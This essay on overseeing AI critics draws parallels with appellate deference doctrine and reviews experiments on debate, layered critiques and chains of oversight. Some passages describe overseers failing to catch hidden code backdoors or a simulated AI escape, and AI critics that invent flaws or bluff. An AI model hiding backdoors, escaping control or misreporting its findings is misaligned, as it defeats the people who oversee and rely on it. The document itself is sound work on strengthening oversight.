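| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | No reliable change | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | No reliable change | 67% | 53% |

The gain depended partly on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 because the judge's score without a critic was higher.

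In the three pairs that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and did not reject noticeably more correct ones. The critic gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail. A second model arguing for its own solution did not produce the same gain on the programming problems.

The critic did not help in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. These judges also did less checking when they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

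Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that improved, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same after the two sides replied to each other. A company that wants a ruling on finished work could therefore save money by asking for one critique and no rebuttals. Rebuttals may still be worthwhile against a critic that has learned to bluff, which these critics were not trained to do.

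In the pairs that benefited, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so an overseer that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. These results therefore do not show that the judge improved on deferring to the critic. The judge's checking would have been more valuable if the critic had been less reliable than usual on some problems and the judge had noticed.

### Four supervisors and one rejected paper

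Scientific peer review is a harder case because experts often disagree about whether a paper deserves publication, and there is no answer key. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. They propose that someone else check whether the evidence supports the criticism, whether the critic has understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to affect the decision.

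The experiment used one paper that a leading AI conference had rejected. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without giving the paper a score. Four supervisors, all researchers or doctoral students in AI, then read the critique and scored the paper. They could also consult the paper itself, and two did.

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 |
| Supervisors who read the AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 |

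On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought the process improved the quality of their work. The fourth, one of the two who had opened the paper, thought it lowered the quality and worried that the AI critique might be biased.

The four supervisors may have agreed closely because they had all read the same list of strengths and weaknesses, which could have pulled them towards the same borderline score. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The agreement therefore doesn't establish that the critique helped the supervisors see the paper accurately. With one paper and four supervisors, the trial can show that the process is workable but not that it leads to better decisions. The original reviewers were also different people, and their scores were recorded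 after the authors had replied to them.

When the same AI read its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and found nothing wrong with the critique. It found at least one fault in each of the four human reviews. This is a single case, but it is a reason not to let a critic act as its own overseer.

Previous exposure to a piece of work can also affect an AI's judgement. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and criticise proofs of open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier attempts accepted a version of the proof seven times, while a critic that had not seen them rejected all seven. Human referees later judged the submitted solution incomplete, so the second critic seems to have been right.

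### Checking whether a reported flaw exists

Overseers need a way to catch critics that invent flaws. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, provides an extreme example. Some systems made confident, specific criticisms of a paper's figures even though they had received only its text. An overseer who knew what the critic had received could reject such a criticism without understanding the science.

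An AI critique can contain more mistakes than a human one and still be more useful. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study involving 45 scientists and 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of how correct, important and well supported the criticisms were, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. Overseers should therefore judge each criticism separately, because accepting a whole review would keep its mistakes and rejecting it would lose its useful points.

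The AI reviews in that study also overlapped with one another much more than the human reviews did, so when two AI critics report the same flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

A second model can do some of the checking. The AAAI conference tried out AI-written reviews for its 2026 meeting and used another model to check them for specific problems, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The organisers also searched a random sample of 100 reviews for invented citations.

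Shao and colleagues built a more thorough procedure around the model they had trained to check whether the flaws in a critique were real. They report that this kind of checking is easier than finding flaws from scratch, and that models learn it from fewer examples. The procedure has three steps:

1. A verifier analyses the same proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the checking model assesses it several times. The analysis counts only if most of these assessments confirm it.
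3. If enough of the harshest analyses survive, the proof gets their low score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets full marks. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a human expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human scoring, and its scores agreed well with expert judgement when the researchers checked them. The people still involved could concentrate on cases the models could not settle, much as the Supreme Court takes cases on which lower courts disagree.

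Repeating the analysis protects against missed flaws as well as invented ones. If a verifier has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the verifier does not understand the relevant mathematics, it may miss the flaw every time. The checking model can't catch the flaw then, because it examines only the flaws that the verifier reports.

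### What developers report about critics in use

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how programmers respond to AI critics in everyday work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that examines every pull request at OpenAI. When it leaves a comment, the pull request's author changes the code 52.7% of the time. The rate is 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. More than 80% of users' reactions to its comments are positive.

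Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers mark less than 1% of its AI critic's findings as incorrect. The critic uses several AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request and try to filter out false reports before a person sees them. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the critic. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

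Programmers don't necessarily reject nearly half of OpenAI's comments and almost none of Anthropic's. An author may leave the code alone because a comment is correct but trivial, and an engineer may ignore a false report without marking it as incorrect. Authors may also change code in response to a false report because a small change takes less time than an argument. Like any override rate without an answer key, these figures can't show whether programmers defer too much or too little.

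OpenAI deliberately trained its reviewer to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments with the greatest expected value, which they calculate as

(chance the comment is correct × cost saved) − cost of checking − (chance it is incorrect × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment costs $20 and a false alarm does another $30 of damage. A comment about a bug that would cost $500 is then worth making if it has more than about a 9% chance of being correct, while a comment about a $40 bug needs more than a 71% chance. A well-designed critic will therefore be wrong more often when it reports serious bugs than when it reports small ones, so an overseer should not assume that a report is more reliable because the bug it describes is serious.

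Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. A critic that leaves out doubtful problems makes this more likely, because people see few false alarms to remind them it makes mistakes. They report that fewer changes now need bug fixes after being merged into the shared code, an encouraging sign that the critic is catching real problems.

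### Too much deference and too little

Overseers can defer too much and too little at the same time, as people did in the chatbot experiment. The model answered 192 of the 768 questions wrong, and people corrected 72 of these answers, or 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they failed to reach the correct answer on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, or about 18%. To be more accurate than the model alone, they needed to correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they rejected its right ones, but they managed only about twice.

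Telling these people to trust the model more would have led them to keep more of its correct answers but correct fewer of its wrong ones, and telling them to trust it less would have done the reverse. They needed a better way to recognise which answers were wrong, and the most successful experiments provided one. Jain and colleagues used disagreement among the AI's own ratings, and Elasky and colleagues' better critics gave the judge something to test.

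Overseers seem to judge a critic's claim best when they can check it against something in front of them, such as a quotation, a search result or an input that makes a program fail. They do worse when checking requires specialist knowledge, as with the questions on surgery and Lojban. Claims that something does not exist are especially risky, because an overseer who searches poorly and finds nothing may take that as confirmation. In both situations, the experiments mostly found that overseers deferred too much to wrong answers.

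Locating a flaw can also be easier than judging how serious it is. In the *ProofCouncil* experiments, a critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on an unproved technical claim. *ProofCouncil* reports that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was then shown the proof and partly identified the weak point, but thought only minor revisions were needed. It recognised how much was missing only after seeing a human solution. An overseer of the payments program could similarly agree with the critic that a role check is missing, but misjudge whether to block the release if it didn't know what the missing check would let a customer do.

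## Review passed up through several levels

In the payments case, the human at the top gets one paragraph saying that the critic found no role check and the overseer agreed. Most experiments on overseers have tested one person or model judging one critic. With a third or fourth level, a reviewer must also decide how much weight to give an earlier reviewer's approval.

### A second appeal about the facts

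Courts usually become more reluctant to reopen the facts as a case moves up. In one case, James and Patricia Judge defaulted on a loan in 1986 and claimed that the lender's representative had agreed at a meeting to restructure the loan and forgive much of the debt. The lender denied this. A bankruptcy judge found no binding agreement, and a district judge upheld the finding because it was not clearly erroneous.

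The couple then appealed to a third court, the Eighth Circuit. In *Judge v. Production Credit Association of the Midlands* (1992), it applied what it called the two-court rule, under which it would not disturb a finding shared by two lower courts without a "very obvious and exceptional showing of error". The quoted phrase comes from a 1949 case about a patent on welding materials, in which the U.S. Supreme Court described itself as a court of law rather than one for correcting factual mistakes.

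The rule can make one judge's opinion look like two. Only the bankruptcy judge had decided whether the lender made the promise. The district judge had decided that this conclusion was not clearly wrong, which a judge can find while still suspecting that the conclusion is wrong. The third court then gave the conclusion more deference because the district judge had deferred to it.

Other appeals judges avoid this by reviewing the bankruptcy court's order independently and giving no deference to the district court in between, according to the Justice Department's *The "Who, What, When, Where, Why, and How" of Appeals in Bankruptcy*. The document cites a decision from the Eighth Circuit itself, three years after the Judges lost, that allowed a district court's conclusions only "some persuasive weight."

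The U.S. Supreme Court also relaxes its rule when courts elsewhere disagree. In *Thomson Spot Welder Company v. Ford Motor Company* (1924), the justices considered whether a patented improvement had taken real invention or only mechanical skill, which they treated as a question of fact. They didn't apply the rule strictly because two appeals courts had reached conflicting decisions about the patent's validity.

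### Several courts, the same witnesses

Agreement between courts means less when they relied on the same evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Gross* (2015) was about the three drugs Oklahoma used in executions. The second and third drugs cause severe pain, so the first, midazolam, has to keep the prisoner unconscious. The prisoners argued that midazolam's effect levels off before it is strong enough to do that, however large the dose. After a three-day hearing, the trial judge believed the state's expert, Roswell Evans, who testified that 500 milligrams would be enough.

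Five justices upheld the finding, partly because several other courts had reached the same conclusion about midazolam. They wrote that their review was "even more deferential" when multiple trial courts had made a finding and multiple appeals courts had affirmed it. They noted in brackets that Evans, the prisoners' main expert, or both had testified in three of the four other cases they listed. Courts that hear the same expert may all accept the same mistake, so those rulings were not independent confirmation.

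Justice Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, also applied the clear-error test, but she examined the basis for Evans's opinion. He had cited no scholarly research and relied mainly on the consumer website drugs.com and a manufacturer's safety sheet. The studies cited by the other side contradicted his theory that midazolam's limit applied in the spinal cord but not in the brain. "Just because a purported expert says something does not make it so," she wrote. If she was right about Evans, further rulings that relied on him would not have made the finding any more reliable.

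Two years later, in *Cooper v. Harris* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court faced the opposite situation, in which two courts had disagreed. A federal trial court had found that North Carolina drew two congressional districts mainly on the basis of race. A state court had seen the facts differently in a separate lawsuit, so North Carolina argued that the federal finding did not deserve the usual deference.

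Justice Kagan rejected the argument. She accepted as common sense that a finding is more likely to be plainly wrong if some judges disagree with it, all else being equal. But as the Supreme Court had recognised in *Anderson*, the same evidence can support two permissible views, and the state court might have taken one and the federal court the other. The justices had to decide only whether the federal court's view was permissible, and they upheld its findings on both districts.

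By the same reasoning, if ten other courts share a finding, a judge has reason to hesitate before calling it clearly wrong, but their agreement doesn't settle whether the evidence in this case supports it. *Cooper* also implies that two opposite findings could both survive clear-error review. So when a human learns that an overseer "upheld" a critic's finding, it matters whether the overseer thought the finding was true or only couldn't show that it was false.

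### What an approval is worth

An invented example shows how much certainty each approval adds. Suppose a critic makes 1,000 findings and 200 are wrong. A deferential reviewer upholds 80% of the wrong findings and 98% of the correct ones, while a fresh reviewer upholds 30% and 90%.

| Approvals a finding has received | Wrong findings left | Correct findings left | Chance that a remaining finding is wrong |
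|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| One deferential | 160 | 784 | 16.9% |
| Two deferential, independent | 128 | 768 | 14.3% |
| Three deferential, independent | 102 | 753 | 12.0% |
| Three deferential, the later two copying the first | 160 | 784 | 16.9% |
| One fresh | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |

Each approval multiplies the odds of a mistake by the share of wrong findings the reviewer upholds, divided by the share of correct findings the reviewer upholds. This ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, for a deferential reviewer and 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33, for a fresh reviewer. It would take six independent deferential approvals to lower the odds more than one fresh approval does.

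But the fresh reviewer also rejects 80 correct findings, compared with 47 for the three independent deferential reviewers. In total, the fresh reviewer makes 140 mistakes of both kinds and the three deferential reviewers make 149, so the two methods are about equally accurate overall. The company should prefer the three deferential reviewers if rejecting a correct finding does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as accepting a false one.

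That comparison assumes that the deferential reviewers judge independently. If the later ones just follow the first, their approvals add nothing, although the human still sees three approvals. If each later reviewer follows half the time and judges independently otherwise, the risk after three approvals is 14.4%. Under the two-court rule, reviewers are supposed to give weight to earlier approvals, which pushes them toward following. The more closely they obey the rule, the less the next level can learn from their approval.

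### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues propose that judging becomes easier at higher levels, which would make those levels more useful. One reason they give is that people find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to judge one by itself.

Their first experiment used only people. Thirty-two graduates worked on multiple-choice tests of 64 questions each, with up to 20 minutes for each question at each level. Some answered the questions, some compared answers, and others compared the resulting critiques. Because each level builds on the work below it, Wen and colleagues also calculated what a majority vote among ordinary critiques would achieve for about the same total effort:

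| Test | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level on every test. People's confidence rose or stayed the same, and they usually took less time. But a critique of critiques beat the vote by only 0 to 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from having more people consider each question.

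Wen and colleagues added another level of review on two of the tests. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best voting results at similar effort. Each test had 64 questions, so these leads amount to two or three questions.

The next experiment is closer to AI oversight. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 answered questions that were hard for the participants, criticised the answers, and criticised the critiques. People then judged the model's work at each level:

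| Test and model | People answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the model's answers helped people far more than anything added later. In three of the four cases, accuracy fell at the highest level. In the fourth, it fell one level earlier and then rose. These changes are only a few percentage points each and could be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect accuracy to improve steadily as chains get longer.

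People were more accurate than the model's preceding work in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so they usually did better than they would have by copying it. But in mathematics with the larger model, their lead shrank from 8.6 points when they judged critiques to 1.6 points one level higher.

When models did all the judging, critiques at any level rarely improved much on the original answers. Wen and colleagues looked more closely at questions that two models often got wrong, and sorted the results by what the higher critic had received:

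| What the highest critic received | Gemma 2 9B correct | Qwen2.5 14B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct critiques | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| One correct and one wrong | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Two wrong critiques | 2.7% | 1.3% |

When the critiques disagreed, the highest critic did about as well as it would have by choosing between them at random. When both were wrong, it almost never recovered, even though it could see the original question and all the earlier work. Gemma recovered less often at each higher level: 13.6% of the time when judging two wrong answers, 4.8% when judging two wrong critiques, and 2.7% at the top. The critics behaved much like judges under a very strict two-court rule, although nobody had told them to defer.

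Both models are small and date from 2024, and Wen and colleagues had not trained them to criticise critiques. The DeepSeekMath-V2 result was that checking reported flaws is easier than finding them. This supports the idea that judging a critique can be easier than writing one, but it does not show that the advantage lasts for several more levels.

### Chains in which every step must succeed

In the approval example, a wrong finding survives only if every reviewer misses it, but in other chains a single failure can ruin the result. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of this second kind. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, people trust the stronger model and have it oversee the next. If an untrustworthy model gets through at any step, all the later steps depend on it.

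To measure a single step, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess that turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If the opponent's rating is higher by *d* points, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

So an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Each model got separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues then estimated how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard that also uses Elo scores. From the fitted lines, they calculated the chance that a whole chain would succeed when the final opponent's general ability was 400 points above the first overseer's:

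| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that someone has hidden a malicious flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best number of steps. The result for Debate looks better than it is because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues tested models that spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the 400-point figures are extrapolated from the fitted lines and show only how success might fall as the gap grows.

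Adding steps makes each one easier, because the two models are closer in ability, but it also adds another chance to fail. The best number depends on how much the game favours the overseer when both players are equally capable. Suppose both roles benefit equally from general ability, the total gap is 400 points, and the overseer's advantage between equals is *A* points. With *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

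(1 / (1 + 10^((400/*n* − *A*)/400)))^*n*

| Overseer's advantage between equals | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

If the game gives the overseer no advantage, extra steps only make oversight less likely to succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is also best when the game strongly favours the opponent. When it strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of the gap, so about nine steps are best for a gap of 1,500 points.

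In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped overseers more than opponents, and the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, it helped opponents more, and two steps were best for a middle range of gaps but only one for larger gaps. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. The backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, so a flaw spread across several files of a payments program could be much harder to find.

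Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. They warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make failure more or less likely. For example, if three independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three will succeed 51% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, all three will succeed 80% of the time. Shared weaknesses do less harm when every step must succeed than when one alert reviewer in a chain is enough.

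### Mistakes that every level shares

AI reviewers are likely to share weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons why errors in AI safety research may occur together. AI agents may have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or have learned from the same data and reward model. The people who review their work may have the same biases. Separate projects may rely on the same methods and assumptions.

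Their example is a set of ten papers that all suggest a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. If the papers were independent, together they would be strong evidence. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong. The midazolam rulings had a similar weakness, since several depended on the same experts.

In the approval example, a shared weakness quickly limits the value of adding reviewers. Three independent fresh approvals would reduce the chance of a mistake from 20% to 0.9%. If the reviewers are identical copies that always reach the same conclusion, the chance falls only to 7.7%, the same as after one approval. Now suppose the reviewers differ, but the same tenth of the critic's wrong findings is undetectable to all of them. If each still upholds 30% of wrong findings overall and they are otherwise independent,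 the chance of a mistake after three approvals is 3.6%. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones that no reviewer of this kind could catch, so a fourth would hardly help.

Using different models at different levels may help, but their errors may not be independent. A company could measure the overlap by giving all of its reviewers the same false findings and counting how many they all uphold. If three reviewers each uphold 30% of the findings and their errors are independent, all three should uphold the same false finding about 3% of the time. A much higher figure would mean that the reviewers share a weakness, at least on the kinds of mistake tested.

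Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that a hard question can always be divided into smaller ones that someone can answer reliably. For example, a person deciding whether a new AI system is safe may have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could undermine every conclusion that cites the experiment. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

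The payments case has a smaller version of this problem. The company can split "Is this flaw serious enough to block the release?" into questions about who can reach the refund function, how much money they could take, and how soon someone would notice. Answering the last question may still require guessing how support staff will behave. If every critic has learned the same optimistic view of them, another level of critics will probably make the same guess.

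### The human at the top sees least

A higher court may defer more on the facts, but it can still read the same record as the court below. That is how Supreme Court Justice Sotomayor could trace Evans's opinion back to a website, even though two lower courts had accepted the opinion.

In the payments case, each level passes up less than it received. The human has one paragraph, so she has to defer most on the facts she is least able to check. She can't tell whether the critic followed every path to the refund function, and she may not know which paths exist. She is much better able to judge what the specification means, because she can read the relevant sentence herself.

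The overseer's agreement gives her little evidence about the facts. The forty lines it sees would look the same whether or not a role check exists elsewhere, so it would uphold correct and wrong findings equally often. In the approval arithmetic, its approval would multiply the odds of a mistake by 1, leaving them unchanged. An approval is evidence for a factual claim only if the reviewer had some chance of noticing that the claim was false. The overseer's approval may still show that the critic quoted the refund function correctly, and the human should count it as evidence of that.

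Adding levels can narrow the gap in ability between each reviewer and the next, which Engels and colleagues found can help when the task favours the overseer. But if every level summarises the one below, more levels leave the human further from the program. Neither Engels and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested a chain in which the record shrinks at each level. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the highest critics had the full record and still rarely recovered from mistakes made below them.

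The human could ask for less summarising, but she has time to read only a little more. She would learn more by having someone with access to the whole program re-examine a few findings without first seeing the critic's conclusion. But if the overseer chooses those findings, a mistake that the overseer doesn't recognise may never reach her. Bowkis and colleagues point out a similar problem with having an AI agent select a few key papers for people to read, which makes the evidence easier to combine but requires people to trust the agent's selection.

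## A deference rule for AI overseers, applied to one case

A one-paragraph summary can make a critic's guess look like the result of a careful search. Courts run a similar risk whenever appeals judges defer, and they reduce it by controlling what trial judges must write down and how appeals judges may use it. Four of these controls carry over to AI oversight fairly directly. Together with the standards of review, the formal models and the experiments on critics, they suggest a rule for overseers, though the rule is an inference and has not been tested.

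### Findings in writing

When an American federal court decides a case without a jury, *Rule 52* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2010) requires it to "find the facts specially and state its conclusions of law separately". The rule also bars appeals judges from setting aside findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous, so a trial judge has to explain a decision to receive deference on it.

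The committee responsible for the rule wrote in 1946 that findings help the judge reach a decision, help appeals judges review it, and show later courts exactly what the judge decided. It wanted findings to be brief, definite and limited to the points in dispute. They also had to be the judge's own conclusions, rather than "the long, often argumentative statements of successful counsel".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amadeo v. Zant* (1988) shows how vague findings can cause trouble. A Georgia jury convicted Tony Amadeo of murder in 1977 and recommended a death sentence. Nine months later, a lawyer working on a separate voting case went through 20 to 30 years of jury lists and found a handwritten, unsigned note with the district attorney's instructions for limiting the number of black people and women on juries. Amadeo could challenge his jury this late if officials had hidden the scheme and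 his lawyers had not deliberately passed up the challenge.

A federal trial judge found in Amadeo's favour on both points. One of Amadeo's lawyers had testified that the defence made a "tactical decision" not to object to the jury, but two other witnesses contradicted this. The judge did not say clearly which evidence he relied on or whether he disbelieved the lawyers, and the appeals court disagreed with his findings. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court because the record contained enough evidence to support the judge. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the appeals court might have deferred without dispute if the judge had identified that evidence. But the judge's lack of precision did not entitle the appeals court to find the facts itself.

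A critic should therefore list its factual claims separately from its judgements and cite evidence for each. If it claims that something does not exist, it should list the places it searched. A critic that repeats another critic's description without checking it should say so, because it has made no finding of its own.

### Opening the cited material

Appeals judges normally consider only what the trial court had before it. According to Harris and Li (2013) in *Supplementing the Record in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, this restriction exists because appeals courts have no way to check whether a new document is genuine.

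Appellate judges may look beyond the trial record in three narrow cases. They may add something that the trial court relied on but that someone left out by accident, such as sworn testimony that both sides cited but nobody filed correctly. They may accept a fact that is beyond reasonable dispute. Most circuits also let judges add material when justice requires it, though judges rarely do so.

The practical problem is much smaller for software, because an overseer can compare a file with the company's stored copy. The overseer can safely open anything the critic cites, including a file the critic forgot to attach. It should also open any line the worker model cites in an objection. Similarly, the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure's *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal* has the appealing side help assemble the record by ordering the parts of the transcript it considers necessary.

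The overseer should not search the rest of the program itself. In a partial search, it might find a line that seems to settle the matter and miss another that changes what the first one does. The critic and the worker would also have no chance to point out the mistake.

### Sending back a critique with a gap

In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what appeals judges should do when a finding is missing. Black employees at a railway-car factory in Bessemer, Alabama, challenged its seniority system, under which most workers who moved to another department lost their seniority. The system was lawful unless someone had created or kept it in order to discriminate. The trial judge found no such intention, but he had treated the motives of one union, the machinists, as irrelevant to a system the company had negotiated with a different union, the steelworkers.

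The Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, held that the judge should have considered the machinists' motives. It then decided for itself that the machinists had wanted to exclude black workers, that the steelworkers had gone along with this, and that the seniority system was unlawful.

The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit. Justice Byron White wrote that when a legal mistake leaves a finding missing, appeals judges should normally send the case back so that the trial judge can make it. They may make the finding themselves only if the record permits just one answer. A reviewer who spots a gap can easily overestimate how much depends on it. White pointed out that the missing finding in this case would not have settled it. Even if the machinists had meant to discriminate and the steelworkers had acquiesced, that would not prove that the steelworkers shared that purpose.

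Sending a case back takes time. The Pullman workers had sued in 1971, and by 1982 trial courts had heard their case three times. An overseer can limit the delay by asking a precise question, as an earlier panel did in Amadeo's case. The panel thought the record was too thin, so it asked the trial judge how officials had selected the jurors and whether their method was too well hidden to discover. The judge then held a hearing where four lawyers testified.

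An overseer should likewise send an incomplete critique back with a specific question instead of guessing the answer. It is reasonable to send each claim back only once. If the critic still provides no evidence, the overseer should treat the claim as unproven and, if the possible loss is large, ask someone else to investigate.

### Mistakes that do not change the decision

Rule 61 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires judges to disregard errors that do not affect any party's substantial rights. Lawyers call these harmless errors.

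Daughety and Reinganum (2000), in *Appealing judgments*, give an exact account of one kind. In their model, a trial court has to decide whether a defendant is liable. It scores how strongly each side's evidence, taken alone, points to liability, then combines the scores according to how broadly it reads the law. In a case against a cigarette company, for example, a broad reading might make the company responsible for harm to people who breathe other people's smoke. If the two scores are *P* and *D* and the breadth is *b*, the combined score is

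((*P*^*b* + *D*^*b*) / 2)^(1/*b*)

Suppose the plaintiff's evidence scores 0.9, the defendant's scores 0.2, and the defendant is liable if the combined score is at least 0.5:

| Breadth of the law | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.550 | Liable |
| 0.8 | 0.525 | Liable |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | Borderline |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | Not liable |

If the trial court used 1.0 and the appeals judges think the right figure is 0.8, the trial court read the law too broadly, but the defendant is liable on either reading. The appeals judges will reverse only if they think the figure should be below about 0.6. They have given the trial court's reading no weight, even though leaving the decision alone may look like deference to it.

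An overseer can apply the same test by correcting the critic's mistake and asking whether the decision would change. If it wouldn't, the overseer should leave the decision as it is but record the mistake, because a critic that often makes harmless mistakes may soon make a harmful one.

A fixed list of harmless mistakes would cause trouble in code review, because the same mistake can be harmless in one case and harmful in another. A wrong file name is harmless if the overseer can still find the quoted line, but not if the critic has quoted an old file that the program no longer uses. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similarly rigid rule, which presumed that certain errors were harmful, and told judges to examine the record in each case.

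### When a full recheck is worth its cost

Reading the cited material takes little work compared with examining the whole program again. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) compares a similar pair of options for courts. Judges could take a preliminary look at a case before deciding whether to hear a full appeal, or go straight to the full appeal.

In his example, a preliminary look costs $20,000, a full appeal costs $100,000, and reversing the decision is worth $250,000 to society. After the look, the chance of reversal is either 90% (encouraging) or 10% (discouraging). If the chance was 30% before the look, the result must be encouraging a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. An encouraging result leads to a full appeal, with an average net benefit of 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000 = $125,000. A discouraging result ends the case. The look is therefore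 worth 0.25 × $125,000 − $20,000 = $11,250.

| Initial chance of reversal | Net benefit of looking first | Net benefit of a full appeal at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$12,188 | −$62,500 | Neither |
| 30% | $11,250 | −$25,000 | Look first |
| 50% | $42,500 | $25,000 | Look first |
| 80% | $89,375 | $100,000 | Full appeal |

Looking first is best when the initial chance is between about 23% and 69%. Higher stakes reduce the chance needed to justify a full appeal. If a reversal were worth $1 million, even a 15% chance would justify the cost.

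This suggests that an overseer should read the cited material first, then do a full recheck if serious doubt remains or the stakes are high. An objection from the worker can also justify a recheck, but only if the overseer can test it, for example by checking a particular line that the objection cites. Daughety and Reinganum show that an appeals court with no information of its own learns nothing from the fact that a losing party has appealed, because losing parties will then appeal either every time or never.

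### The proposed rule

The overseer applies a different degree of deference to each claim in a critique:

| Type of claim | Deference | What the overseer checks | What triggers fresh review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a visible passage contains | None | The passage itself, after software has matched the quotation to the original | Always fresh |
| What unseen material contains or lacks | High | Whether the critic lists where it looked and its citations support the claim | High stakes, a poor track record on such claims, or conflict with visible evidence |
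| What the specification means | None | The relevant sentence, with its definitions and exceptions | Always fresh, with a human deciding if the reading will govern later releases |
| Whether the facts meet a precise rule | Moderate | Whether the critic quoted the official rule and applied every part of it | The critic changed the rule, or one of the underlying facts needs fresh review |
| Whether the facts meet a vague standard | Low | The critic's reasons | Always fresh |
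| A choice that the company has left to the critic | High | Whether the choice is within the limits the company set | The choice falls outside those limits |

Fresh review of unseen material requires someone with access to the whole program to examine the question again, preferably by running a test. The overseer cannot do this from the forty lines it has. If an AI model does the review, it should be a different model from the critic.

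The company has to define the triggers in advance. For example, it could count a possible loss above $10,000 as high stakes, and an error rate above 10% on a type of claim as a poor track record. It should build these thresholds into software, because a busy overseer could start ignoring triggers it was free to interpret. Busy appeals courts have similarly reversed less often without any change in their written standards.

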